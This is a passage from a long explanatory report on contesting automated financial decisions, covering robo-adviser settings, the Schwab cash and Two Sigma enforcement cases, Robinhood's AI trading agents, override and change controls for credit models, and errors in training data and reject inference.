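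People who could adjust the predictions also made smaller errors. The average error was 128 bicycles for those who could not adjust them, 110 for those who could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 for those who could adjust them freely. But the model's own error was about 80, so the benefit came mainly from using the model more, and most changes made its predictions worse.

The effect on willingness probably carries over to investing, where people also dislike giving up control. The effect on accuracy is more doubtful. A bicycle forecast has a right answer, and most people know that fewer people cycle in the rain. A client who moves a risk slider may be expressing a preference that nobody else can correct, or reacting to last month's market. The experiment also lasted about 20 minutes, while an investor may adjust her portfolio for decades.

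A slider would let Clara offset the firm's forecast cut, if she knew about the cut. Lowering her risk aversion to 2.4 would bring her back to 51% in stocks. But the firm's records would then describe her as someone who likes risk, which could count against her if she later complained that her portfolio was too risky. She would do better to have the firm record that she disagreed with its forecast.

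### When is an investment decision wrong?

A loss alone does not prove an error, so Clara has to show that something was wrong with how the firm chose the portfolio. There are at least four ways to do this:

| Ground for a dispute | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable advice | Clara's answers imply 51% in stocks, but the firm puts in 77% | Her recorded answers and the firm's conversion rule |
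| Undisclosed setting | The firm uses a 4% forecast while telling clients 5% | A dated record of its forecasts |
| Conflict of interest | The firm chooses funds that pay it more | Internal analyses and figures for its revenue |
| Fault | The firm enters the standard deviation, 0.18, in place of the variance, and puts 9% in stocks | A rerun of the calculation |

A person can also cause a fault, as when an employee altered the trading models at Two Sigma. Some faults help the client by luck. With only 9% in stocks, Clara would lose less in a crash, but the decision would still be wrong by the firm's own method.

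The formula also shows which errors are worth disputing. The loss in value grows with the square of the error in the share. If 51% is right for Clara, holding 41% is equivalent to losing 0.05% of her money a year for certain, or about 26 on a portfolio of 50,000. Holding 77% costs about 0.32%, or 160. Small differences over risk scores therefore matter less to one client than they seem to, but the losses can add up if the same small difference affects a million clients.

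### Schwab's cash

A setting can benefit the firm at the client's expense even when the calculations are correct. One example is Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, the robo-adviser of the American brokerage Charles Schwab. Between March 2015 and November 2018, it kept between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

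Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found otherwise. According to the SEC's press release, *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that the cash would lower clients' returns in most market conditions without lowering their risk. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports that the SEC said Schwab had set the cash level partly to make up for charging no advisory fee.

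In effect, clients paid a fee equal to the share of their money held in cash times the bank's margin. If the margin was 2 percentage points, a client with 50,000 would have paid 60 a year with 6% in cash and 294 with 29.4%. She could have seen the cash in her account, but not the analysis showing that it was bad for her, and no answer on a questionnaire would have revealed that analysis.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, and to hire an independent consultant to review what they told clients. They settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested those findings. SEC examiners, who can demand internal documents, contributed to the investigation, and a client acting alone would have found the case very hard to prove.

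Feng and colleagues list other conflicts that clients may not see. A robo-adviser can favour its own company's funds, or earn money from routing orders, lending out clients' securities, or sharing revenue with affiliates. Charging a percentage of assets instead of sales commissions avoids some of the conflicts that human advisers have, but it does not prevent these.

### Duties to give suitable advice

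European law deals most directly with unsuitable advice. Under Article 25 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). It may then recommend or make only investments that suit the client. Under Article 54 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/565, automating the service does not reduce the firm's responsibility. The firm must also take reasonable steps to ensure that clients understand its questions and that their answers are consistent.

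A firm that manages a retail client's portfolio must explain in its regular reports how the investments meet the client's preferences and objectives, which gives Clara a specific explanation to dispute. But the law does not set a correct share for stocks, and a firm could probably defend either 44% or 51% as suitable for her. She would have a much stronger case if the firm had put 77% of her portfolio in stocks.

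In the United States, robo-advisers are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as Capponi and colleagues note, and must act in the client's best interest. This duty covers conflicts of interest as well as suitability. The Schwab settlement rested on the same Act's ban on fraud. Clients have limited power to enforce the fiduciary duty themselves. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that they can sue under the Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid for it, but not for damages. Otherwise, they depend on the SEC, state law or arbitration.

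Brokers have a narrower duty. Since 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment or a strategy. The rule does not apply if the customer decides for herself and the broker only carries out the order. Whether the rule covers an AI system that picks investments therefore depends largely on whether its picks count as recommendations.

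### Agents that trade for clients

In May 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account. On 29 September, it announced in-app agents that customers instruct in plain English. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, although Robinhood (2026) said only that the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. The brokerages eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

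More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by then, and the agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts calls these uses transactions, but the tools also look up prices and balances, so the number of trades must be much lower. The agents' tool use averages about 200 times a day per customer, which is too many for anyone to follow closely.

Customers control much more than a risk score:

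- **Set:** They choose the model, the strategy, how much money to put in the agent's separate account and how much it can trade at a time. The built-in agent asks for approval before each trade unless the customer turns this off.
- **See:** Every order appears in the account's history, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, and a tool can simulate an order and return warnings before the agent places it. Customers also get a notification of each trade, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.
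- **Stop:** They can disconnect a connected agent at any time and cancel orders that are still open. Robinhood also plans to offer "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly and that customers can turn off.

The separate account limits how much an agent can lose. However, Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history in all of a customer's Robinhood accounts, although it can trade in only one.

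Pausing an agent does not cancel or reverse orders it has already submitted, according to Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, an undated set of terms for employees testing an early version. Under these terms, testers could ask to see and correct the information the agent stored about them, but they had to send complaints elsewhere because the agent would not pass them on. The terms for customers may differ.

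Along with this control, customers take on nearly all the responsibility. Robinhood tells them that all investment decisions are theirs, even when the agent trades without asking. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* adds that the company does not supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents. Roberts reports that the company does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and compares following one to asking a friend. If regulators accept this, Clara could not complain that an agent's trades were unsuitable for her.

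They may not accept it. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that Robinhood's terms do not settle the regulatory questions, and Roberts also considers the liability unclear. The comparison with a friend is weak because a friend does not usually have access to one's brokerage account. It is weaker still for the built-in agents, because Robinhood selects the available models, connects them to its trading system and promotes them as a way to build strategies.

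For now, a customer's best evidence is her own instruction and the record of orders. If Clara limits each trade to $200 and the agent buys $500 of shares in one trade, she can prove a fault without seeing the model's weights. A vaguer instruction is weaker evidence. For example, Robinhood suggests using a Loop to look for opportunities overnight, which would be of little use if each trade had to wait for Clara's approval in the morning. If she turned approval off and lost money overnight, she would find it hard to show that any trade broke her instruction.

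## What access do staff need to inspect, override and change a model?

Someone inside the firm has to act on a customer's complaint, and the clerk who took Ana's call had no way to do so. Staff can fix a decision by correcting an input, overriding the output or changing a parameter. Only changing a parameter affects every customer, so staff need different access and supervision depending on which of these they can do.

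### One applicant or everyone

Ana needs a corrected input. An employee with write access to her application deletes the false collection and reruns the model, which returns 0.85. The employee needs to see the entry, its source and the debt collector's letter, but not the model's weights. Overriding the decision instead would leave the false debt in the lender's records, and the model would count it against her again if she later asked for a higher limit.

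Ben has nothing to correct, so he needs an override. Suppose a loan officer reads the payslips that show his income recovering and puts his chance of repaying at 0.85. She can override the refusal without affecting anyone else's application. If she is wrong and his chance is still 0.62, the lender should expect to lose about 440.

The lender could also change its rule so that Ben qualifies. His log-odds without the collection are 1.7, and the threshold of 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the weight on collections would have to move from −1.2 to about −0.31. That would approve everyone with a collection whose other features give them a probability between 0.85 and 0.93. These people score between 0.62 and 0.80 with the old weight, and if that weight is right, the lender will lose money on them on average. Few of them will have Ben's excuse. Lowering the threshold to 0.62 would also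 approve Ben, along with every applicant without a collection who scores between 0.62 and 0.80.

A rule is better than individual overrides when the model itself is flawed. If officers keep overriding the model to approve people who fell behind during an illness, and 85% of them repay, the model lacks a useful feature. Overrides would then help only the applicants who happen to reach a sympathetic officer. The Central Bank of the UAE requires the staff who develop and test a bank's model to analyse the reasons for overrides and judge whether a weakness in the model caused them.

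### Do overrides improve lending?

An override helps only if the person making it has relevant information that the model does not use, as some lenders do. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised field experiment with lenders who used an AI-based credit model. Some of the lenders received a slider for adjusting the model's output, and their adjustments improved on what the model did alone. A lender who knows the borrower has more to add than a call-centre clerk working through a queue, so the result is weak evidence about overrides in call centres.

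In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2024) varied how much information evaluators had about applicants and whether the machine's recommendation came with an explanation. Neither extra information nor explanations alone helped evaluators improve on the machine, but with both, they achieved a lower default rate than it did. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider and connect the features in the explanation with facts the machine had overlooked.

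That would mean showing Ben's reviewer both the main reasons for his score and his payslips. The result contrasts with the Financial Conduct Authority's trial, in which members of the public did worse after seeing a model's rule. Professional loan evaluators may be better at asking what a rule has missed, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Loan officers and data scientists may also need different views of the same model. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) held workshops to find out what both groups would need to investigate a loan model's fairness, then built a screen to meet those needs. Most earlier tools for investigating fairness were for AI experts. Workshops are useful for learning what staff ask for, but this may not be what helps them, since participants in the FCA's trial liked the explanations that made them perform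 worse.

A bank can check its officers' judgement by following the loans they approve. At a threshold of 0.80, overrides break even if four in five of the borrowers repay. Suppose an officer approves 20 people the model refused. If she chooses just well enough to break even, between 14 and 18 of them will usually repay. If her judgement adds nothing, and the borrowers all resemble Ben both on paper and in fact, usually between 10 and 15 will repay. A result of 14 or 15 could occur in either case, so the bank needs a lot of overrides before it can judge her. The bank also sees outcomes only for the loans she approves, so her record never shows which refusals were wrong.

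### Trying again until the loan passes

Staff who cannot override a model can get the same result by changing what they type into it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) found this at a major European bank in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*. The bank based its decisions on recorded facts and gave loan officers no discretion over the result, but it rewarded them for the volume of loans they made. Officers could enter an application, see the result and enter it again with different inputs.

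Loan officers made more attempts when an application fell just short of the cut-off than when it just passed, and did the same after the bank changed the cut-off. Loans that had taken more attempts also defaulted more often, which suggests that officers were manipulating the figures rather than taking more care over borderline cases and fixing their typing mistakes.

The invented scorecard shows why an officer might be tempted to adjust the income figure in borderline cases. An applicant who scores 0.79 needs only about 1,500 more in income to pass, which an officer could find by counting a bonus generously. Ben needs another 22,000, which is too much to explain as rounding.

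Counting attempts would catch some of this. But an officer who can read the weights can work out the income needed for approval and enter it the first time, so the log shows only one attempt. Read access to the weights therefore makes write access to inputs more dangerous. A sensible compromise is to let staff run what-if queries on a separate copy of the model, which cannot approve anyone, and to require a supporting document for every input changed in the real application.

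The document distinguishes Ana's case from the manipulated ones, since an employee who deletes her collection record is also re-entering a failed application until it passes. The direction of score changes can't reliably show which corrections are honest. Correcting random typing mistakes lowers scores as often as it raises them, but customers only complain about errors that hurt them, so even honest staff who handle complaints will mostly raise scores.

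Favouritism is another danger. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, which covered American regulators' 1997 warning about credit scoring, gave the example of staff who help one applicant improve her qualifications before entering the data, but don't help others. Such selective help could break fair-lending law even if the bank's model treated everyone alike. Goldman Sachs faced a similar complaint when it raised the Apple Card limits of two women with famous husbands.

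### European rules on overrides

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article gives overseers any power over the model's weights. The duties in both articles are among those postponed to December 2027.

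The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation is older and more exact. Its rules on overrides apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against their loans. Under Article 172, these banks must document when staff may override a rating's inputs or outputs, and who approves it. They must also record each override and analyse how the loans later perform, including separately for each person responsible. Article 174 requires human judgement to take into account relevant information that the model leaves out, such as Ben's payslips.

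These rules protect the bank's capital, and they help Ben only incidentally. A bank that never overrode a refusal would have nothing to record and no poor results to explain.

Some countries outside the EU have similar rules. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to identify who may approve overrides and to track the overrides' performance separately. Its rule also covers cases where staff altered inputs or left variables out. In the United Arab Emirates, risk managers must review overrides by business staff before they take effect. That would stop an officer who overrides the model to increase volume, but it would also make Ben wait.

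### America withdraws its old guidance

For 15 years, American banks followed the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who did not build a model should criticise it and be able to get it changed. These people need the incentive to object, the competence to do so, and enough influence to be heard. The guidance also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them.

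Regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among the documents they rescinded. The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, jointly with two other agencies. It keeps the idea of effective challenge but is much less demanding, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

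The new guidance does not cover overrides, and regulators have withdrawn an older document that did, *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In it, the OCC told managers to review how overridden decisions turned out, and listed excessive overrides among the problems examiners had found. Instructions for examiners from the FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, include the same expectation about reviewing overrides. Even so, a large national bank has less written reason to keep records of overrides than it had in March.

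The 2026 guidance's definition of a model also leaves a gap. It covers methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple rules that don't. Ana's scorecard is a model by this definition, but a rule that refuses everyone below 0.80 may not be, even though changing that rule can affect as many people as changing a weight.

For models bought from vendors, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may never receive the code, data or method. The bank should still try to understand the design, check the results against what borrowers later do, and document any adjustments it makes. Even then, it may be unable to tell Ben why his collection counts for as much as it does.

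### The Comptroller's guidance on "super intelligence"

Better Markets wants regulators to extend the April guidance to AI agents and generative AI, such as language models, because excluding them leaves banks to govern the least understood systems themselves. The OCC announced the new approach in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the three agencies say they plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. Quartz (2026) reports that by June every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve already included some discussion of AI, such as how banks organise human review and whether they can shut a system down in an emergency.

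On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these questions. It uses a presidential order's term for AI, "super intelligence", to refer to ordinary AI, including systems that make credit decisions. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology is. A basic program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a scorecard with four weights used to refuse people credit deserves more care than a chatbot that summarises meetings.

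The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A person "in the loop" approves an output before the bank uses it, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. An officer who reads Ben's file before the refusal goes out is in the loop, and a manager who watches the weekly refusal rate is on it. The manager might notice if refusals doubled, but would not notice an individual refusal such as Ana's.

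None of this binds banks. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that on 23 November Better Markets criticised the framework for failing to address the risk that AI rejects creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group also said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

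The complaint about inconsistency looks right. The framework's opening tells examiners that banks don't need to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but according to Morrison Foerster's summary, a later part suggests that boards may establish one. The other two complaints are partly right. The framework mentions boards and accountable executives, and says that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain, but it presents most of this as something a bank "may" do. An applicant who gets no proper reason for a refusal still has to rely on the credit laws of the 1970s.

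### Two Sigma

The best-documented case of an employee changing live parameters comes from Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that manages more than $60 billion and trades for clients using models that predict how securities will perform. In March 2019, employees identified weaknesses in some of these models that could hurt clients' returns, according to InvestmentNews. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that the firm took four years to deal with them.

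The main weakness at Two Sigma was in write access. According to the SEC's January 2025 order, the firm kept some model parameters in a database that many employees could read and alter without restriction. A model could pass every code review and then behave differently because someone had changed a parameter in the database.

The SEC accuses Jian Wu, who developed models at Two Sigma, of secretly manipulating at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023, according to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma*. Securities Docket and ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) report that, according to the indictment, he changed the models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them. Prosecutors also say he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform once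 released.

The changes made his models imitate the firm's other successful models while appearing to be distinct from them, according to Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*. A simplified example shows why that matters. A firm that combines many models wants each new one to add something, so it subtracts whatever the others already predict:

**New model's contribution = its own forecast − *k* × the part that other models already forecast**

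Suppose the existing models forecast that a share will beat the market by 1%, and a new model forecasts 1.1% for mostly the same reasons. With *k* at 1, the new model adds 0.1%, and the combined forecast is 1.1%. If someone secretly sets *k* to 0, the new model adds the full 1.1%, and the combined forecast rises to 2.1%. The developer seems to have found a valuable new signal, and the firm buys far more of the share than it should.

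Such a change does not have to lose money overall, because the borrowed forecasts may be good. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud*, a local newspaper report, credits Wu's modelling with earning Two Sigma $470 million. Hedgeweek's *Ex-Two Sigma quant charged with model manipulation in $170m fraud case* (2025) reports that prosecutors link his changes to $170 million in client losses. Both figures could be true if some portfolios gained while others lost. The clients who lost money had not agreed to the extra risk, and gains in other people's portfolios did not offset their losses.

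According to the indictment, as described in Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), Wu received about $23 million for 2022 and spent part of it on a Manhattan apartment. When the firm found the changes, he allegedly made more to hide what he had done. Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) reports that he admitted in August 2023 to changing models without approval. According to the indictment, the firm dismissed him in 2024.

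Two Sigma repaid the affected funds and accounts $165 million during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, according to the SEC (2025). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. The charges included a failure to supervise, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for January 2025* (2025) ties to the unauthorised changes. The SEC also found that the firm had made departing employees state that they had not complained to any government agency. This separate violation matters here because the employees who knew about the open database were best placed to report it.

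In September 2025, the SEC sued Wu (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025), and prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The Justice Department described him as a fugitive, so no court has tested the allegations.

### Controls that would have helped

Wu allegedly built models, had write access to their live parameters, and earned more when the models seemed to do well. The remedy is to separate these roles. A developer can propose a change, but someone whose pay does not depend on the result should test it on data the developer did not choose. A third person should then install it. Lenders can apply the same principle by not letting loan officers who are paid by volume make the final decision about what income figure to use for an applicant.

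A firm also needs to know which version of a model is running. It can save the approved weights, settings and code together and compare them with the live system every night. With Ana's scorecard, an employee could compare the four numbers by eye. For larger models, a computer can calculate a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the files changes. A nightly check would have exposed the changes at Two Sigma within a day if it had covered the database as well as the code.

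The log of changes should record who made each change and when, the old and new values, and the reason. Nobody who can change a model should be able to edit its log. Otherwise, someone could tamper with a parameter and then alter the log to hide it.

*Approval* is worth little if the approver sees only that a weight will move from −1.2 to −0.31. She should also see how the change would have affected past applicants. If it would have approved 400 of last year's refusals, most of them with a 62% to 80% chance of repaying, she can ask whether the lender wants those loans. She can also check whether nearly all the people who would have lost out belong to one group.

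*Reversal* means restoring the old numbers and correcting the decisions made with the wrong ones. Suppose someone swaps two digits, so that a weight of −1.2 becomes −2.1 for a week. The lender would wrongly refuse people with a collection whose other features put them between 0.93 and 0.97. The lender then has to restore −1.2 for later applicants, rerun the week's applications and write to everyone whose decision changes. An investment firm has to estimate what each portfolio would have earned without the change and repay the difference.

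| | What staff need to see | Who should do it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | The entry, its source and the customer's evidence | Staff who handle complaints | A document for every change |
| Override an output | The whole application, the score, its main reasons and what-if queries | A trained reviewer with no sales target | A written reason, and tracking of later repayments |
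| Change a parameter | Weights, test results and effects on past applicants | Developers, with separate testers and approvers | Saved versions, a protected log and a nightly check |

Strict controls make simple corrections harder. A bank that applied the bottom row to every change would need a committee to delete Ana's false debt. The clerk who answers the telephone could safely correct an input, as long as he files her letter. A small lender may not have enough specialists to give each role in a parameter change to a different person, but it can hire an outside tester, and it probably changes its weights rarely.

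### When the model belongs to a vendor

Most of these controls require the lender to be able to see and store the model's parameters. If the lender uses a vendor's language model to assess applications, the weights usually stay on the vendor's computers. Staff can change the prompt (the instructions that go with each application) and the documents the model reads, such as a credit file or the bank's lending policy. Some vendors let customers train a model further on their own examples, and a bank that runs a model with published weights can alter them directly. Even then, nobody could find a single number among billions that does what the −1.2 does.

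Instructions can have large effects. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took 1,000 real American mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score to create 6,000 versions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo assess them. At a low credit score of 640, the model recommended approving about 95% of white applicants but fewer than 80% of otherwise identical Black applicants. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher to be approved as often as white applicants.

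The researchers then added an instruction to use no bias. The gap in approvals almost disappeared, and the gap in recommended interest rates shrank by about 60%. The lender's staff could have made this change in a minute without changing the model's weights. That is encouraging, but someone could make things worse just as quickly. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and the same instruction may have a larger or smaller effect on a current one. Real applications would also seldom state the applicant's race, but a model might infer it from an address or a name, which is harder to test for.

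A prompt that accompanies every application therefore works like a parameter, and changing it calls for the same testing, approval and records. The effect of changing a prompt is harder to predict than the effect of changing a weight. If the lender told the model to be lenient about debts that arose while someone's income had stopped, Ben might benefit, but so might people who lost their jobs and have not found new ones. The lender could not calculate the effect in advance, so it would have to run the old and new instructions on past applications and compare the decisions.

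As before, staff can help Ana by removing the false collection from the documents and running the application again. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so one approval on the second run would prove little. If the model refused her in 9 of 10 runs with the collection and approved her in 9 of 10 without it, the lender could be fairly confident that the collection had affected the model's decisions. The lender would also need the same version of the model for both sets of runs, and the vendor may have replaced it since her refusal. A lender should therefore get the vendor to agree to keep old versions available, and should save the prompt, documents and output for every decision.

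The lender could avoid much of this trouble by using the language model only to read payslips and bank statements and fill in the applicant's income, and leaving the decision to the scorecard. If Ben's income came out wrong, an employee could find the mistake by checking his payslip. The lender would still have the weight of −1.2 to defend.

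## Can training data be inspected and corrected, and does correcting it change decisions?

A lender will defend a weight of −1.2 by pointing to its training data, in which borrowers with a debt collection repaid less often than others. If those records are wrong, the weight may be wrong too, and Ben would have something to contest even though his own file is accurate. But while deleting one entry from Ana's file reverses the decision about her, correcting one training record hardly affects any decision, even though the training set as a whole shapes all of them.

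Suppose the lender estimated Ben's chance of repaying by looking up 200 past borrowers with the same features. Of these, 124 repaid, or 62%. If one of the 76 recorded defaults is a mistake, correcting it raises the estimate to 125 out of 200, or 62.5%. Reaching the 80% threshold would require 160 repayments, so 36 of the 76 defaults would have to be mistakes.

Thirty-six unrelated typing errors among 76 records are very unlikely, but one systematic fault could cause that many. For example, the lender's software might have recorded "defaulted" whenever a borrower closed an account early by refinancing with another bank. If 40 of the 76 borrowers had refinanced, the real repayment rate would be 164 out of 200, or 82%, and the lender would have been wrongly refusing everyone like Ben.

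Correcting a smaller fault changes decisions only for people near the threshold. In the earlier example, reclassifying 50 defaults shrinks the weight on collections from −1.2 to −0.98. That would get loans for people with a collection who now score between 0.76 and 0.80, but it would raise Ben's score only from 0.62 to 0.67.

### Finding wrong labels

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers have written software that ranks records by how badly they fit the rest of the data. In *TICDA*, Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on 38 public datasets after deliberately changing 20% of the labels. It ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 88% or 89% of the time, depending on the model.

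This would be less impressive at a lender with few errors. If 100 of its 10,000 labels were wrong, the average wrong label would still have about 1,100 correct ones ranked above it. Systematic faults may also be harder to find than random ones. The 40 borrowers who refinanced would look alike and all be labelled "defaulted", so each false label would make the others look more plausible.

A suspicious label may also be correct. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) examined filters of this kind on 1.3 million loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. The filters flagged defaults by high-income borrowers as errors slightly more often than defaults by low-income borrowers. A lender that deleted flagged records automatically would delete real defaults, disproportionately those of high-income borrowers, and its model would then underestimate their risk of default. Staff should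 check the payment history before they change a label.

Some labels are accurate but still misleading. Scoring formulas can count several loan enquiries within 14 days as one. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) used this cut-off to study what happens when a score falls for almost no reason. An extra counted enquiry lowered scores by five points on average. The default rate did not change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those with earlier negative marks. For this second group, which includes Ben because of his collection, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling. These people did default, so there is no error in the labels to correct, but low scores may have helped cause some of the defaults.

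### Groups with few records

An error matters more when the lender has little data. If it had only 20 past borrowers like Ben instead of 200, correcting one label would move his estimate by 5 percentage points.

Chance also matters more when a group has few records, even if every label is right. If a group's true repayment rate is 82%, just above the lender's 80% threshold, there is a 28% chance that fewer than 16 of 20 records show a repaid loan. The lender would then estimate the rate at below 80% and refuse the whole group. With 2,000 records, the chance of an estimate below 80% is about 1%. A lender's data often includes few recent immigrants or young people. Correcting labels won't help these groups much, because the lender needs more records.

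### The people the lender refused

The largest gap in most credit data is the outcomes of refused applicants. In 2012, LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and refused 337,277 applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026), so the outcomes of 86% of applications are unknown. The lender can't always compare refused applicants with similar people it accepted, because 46% of those refused had credit scores below 660, and it lent to no one with a score that low.

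Lenders fill the gap with methods called *reject inference*, which guess the missing outcomes or adjust for them. Testing a guess normally requires the outcomes that are missing. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, avoided this problem because Monedo, an online lender where several of them had worked, had approved some loans at random. They trained models on ordinary data, with different treatments of the refused applicants, and tested them on the random loans. The table gives the chance that each model ranked a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid:

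| Treatment of refused applicants | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 79.8% |
| Label them all as defaults | 66.8% |
| Label them by the current model's predictions | 80.3% |
| Give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them | 80.4% |
| Label them at random, assuming a chosen default rate for each range of scores | 80.4% |
| Label only selected applicants, in several rounds (the researchers' method) | 81.7% |

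The best method gained about two percentage points, and treating every refused applicant as a defaulter made results much worse. Kozodoi and colleagues call the potential of reject inference modest.

Lenders can overestimate a model's accuracy if they test it only on accepted borrowers. In one simulation, this kind of test predicted that 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, but the figure was 21% when the model was tested on all applicants. A lender that defends its model by quoting its accuracy on past loans may therefore be leaving out refused applicants, who are the most likely to complain. Fairness tests can have the same problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that measuring disparity among accepted applicants does not reveal the disparity among those refused.

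Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, gives a reason to doubt that better statistical methods will solve this problem. One standard correction needs a feature that predicts repayment but did not influence who got a loan. Bücker proves that a lender whose scorecard is built to predict default has no such feature, at least among those it could use in the form in which they matter, because any feature that predicts default will affect its decisions.

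Bücker tested this on a German bank's 9,780 applications, which he and two colleagues had analysed in 2013. They had relied on how long applicants had lived at their address, but he now found that this had almost no relation to repayment. The old method implied that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for people who would repay than for people who wouldn't. In his new calculation, the data were consistent with any figure from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

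He also asked how far the bank's data could establish the scorecard's weights for existing customers. Nine weights had looked statistically significant. He then allowed for sampling error and for the possibility that, among applicants with identical recorded features, the bank might have been up to 1.65 times as likely to accept one who would repay as one who would not. With both allowances, the data could establish whether the weight was positive or negative for only one of the nine.

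This weakens any lender's claim that its data prove a weight of −1.2. However, the correct weight may not favour Ben. If staff approved only the most promising applicants with collections, the rest would have repaid less often than the records suggest, and the correct weight would be more negative than −1.2.

The direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. In experiments on three datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to reveal how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. It would cost Ben's lender some money. If it approved 30 of 1,000 refused applicants like him, it might lose about 13,200 and learn the group's repayment rate to within about 17 percentage points. That would be precise enough to expose a serious fault, such as the one with refinanced loans, but not to determine a weight. The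 EU's credit directive leaves little room for such trials, because it allows lending only to people whom an assessment finds likely to repay.

### Tracing a decision to the records behind it

A reviewer who suspects a fault in the training data needs to know which records to check. *Data attribution* measures how much each training record contributed to a particular decision. The obvious method is *leave-one-out retraining*, which removes one record, trains the model again and compares the two predictions. A lender with a million records would have to train a million models to test them all. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls leave-one-out retraining computationally prohibitive for large datasets.

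*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining:

**Change in prediction ≈ sensitivity of the prediction to the weights × change in the weights when the record is removed**

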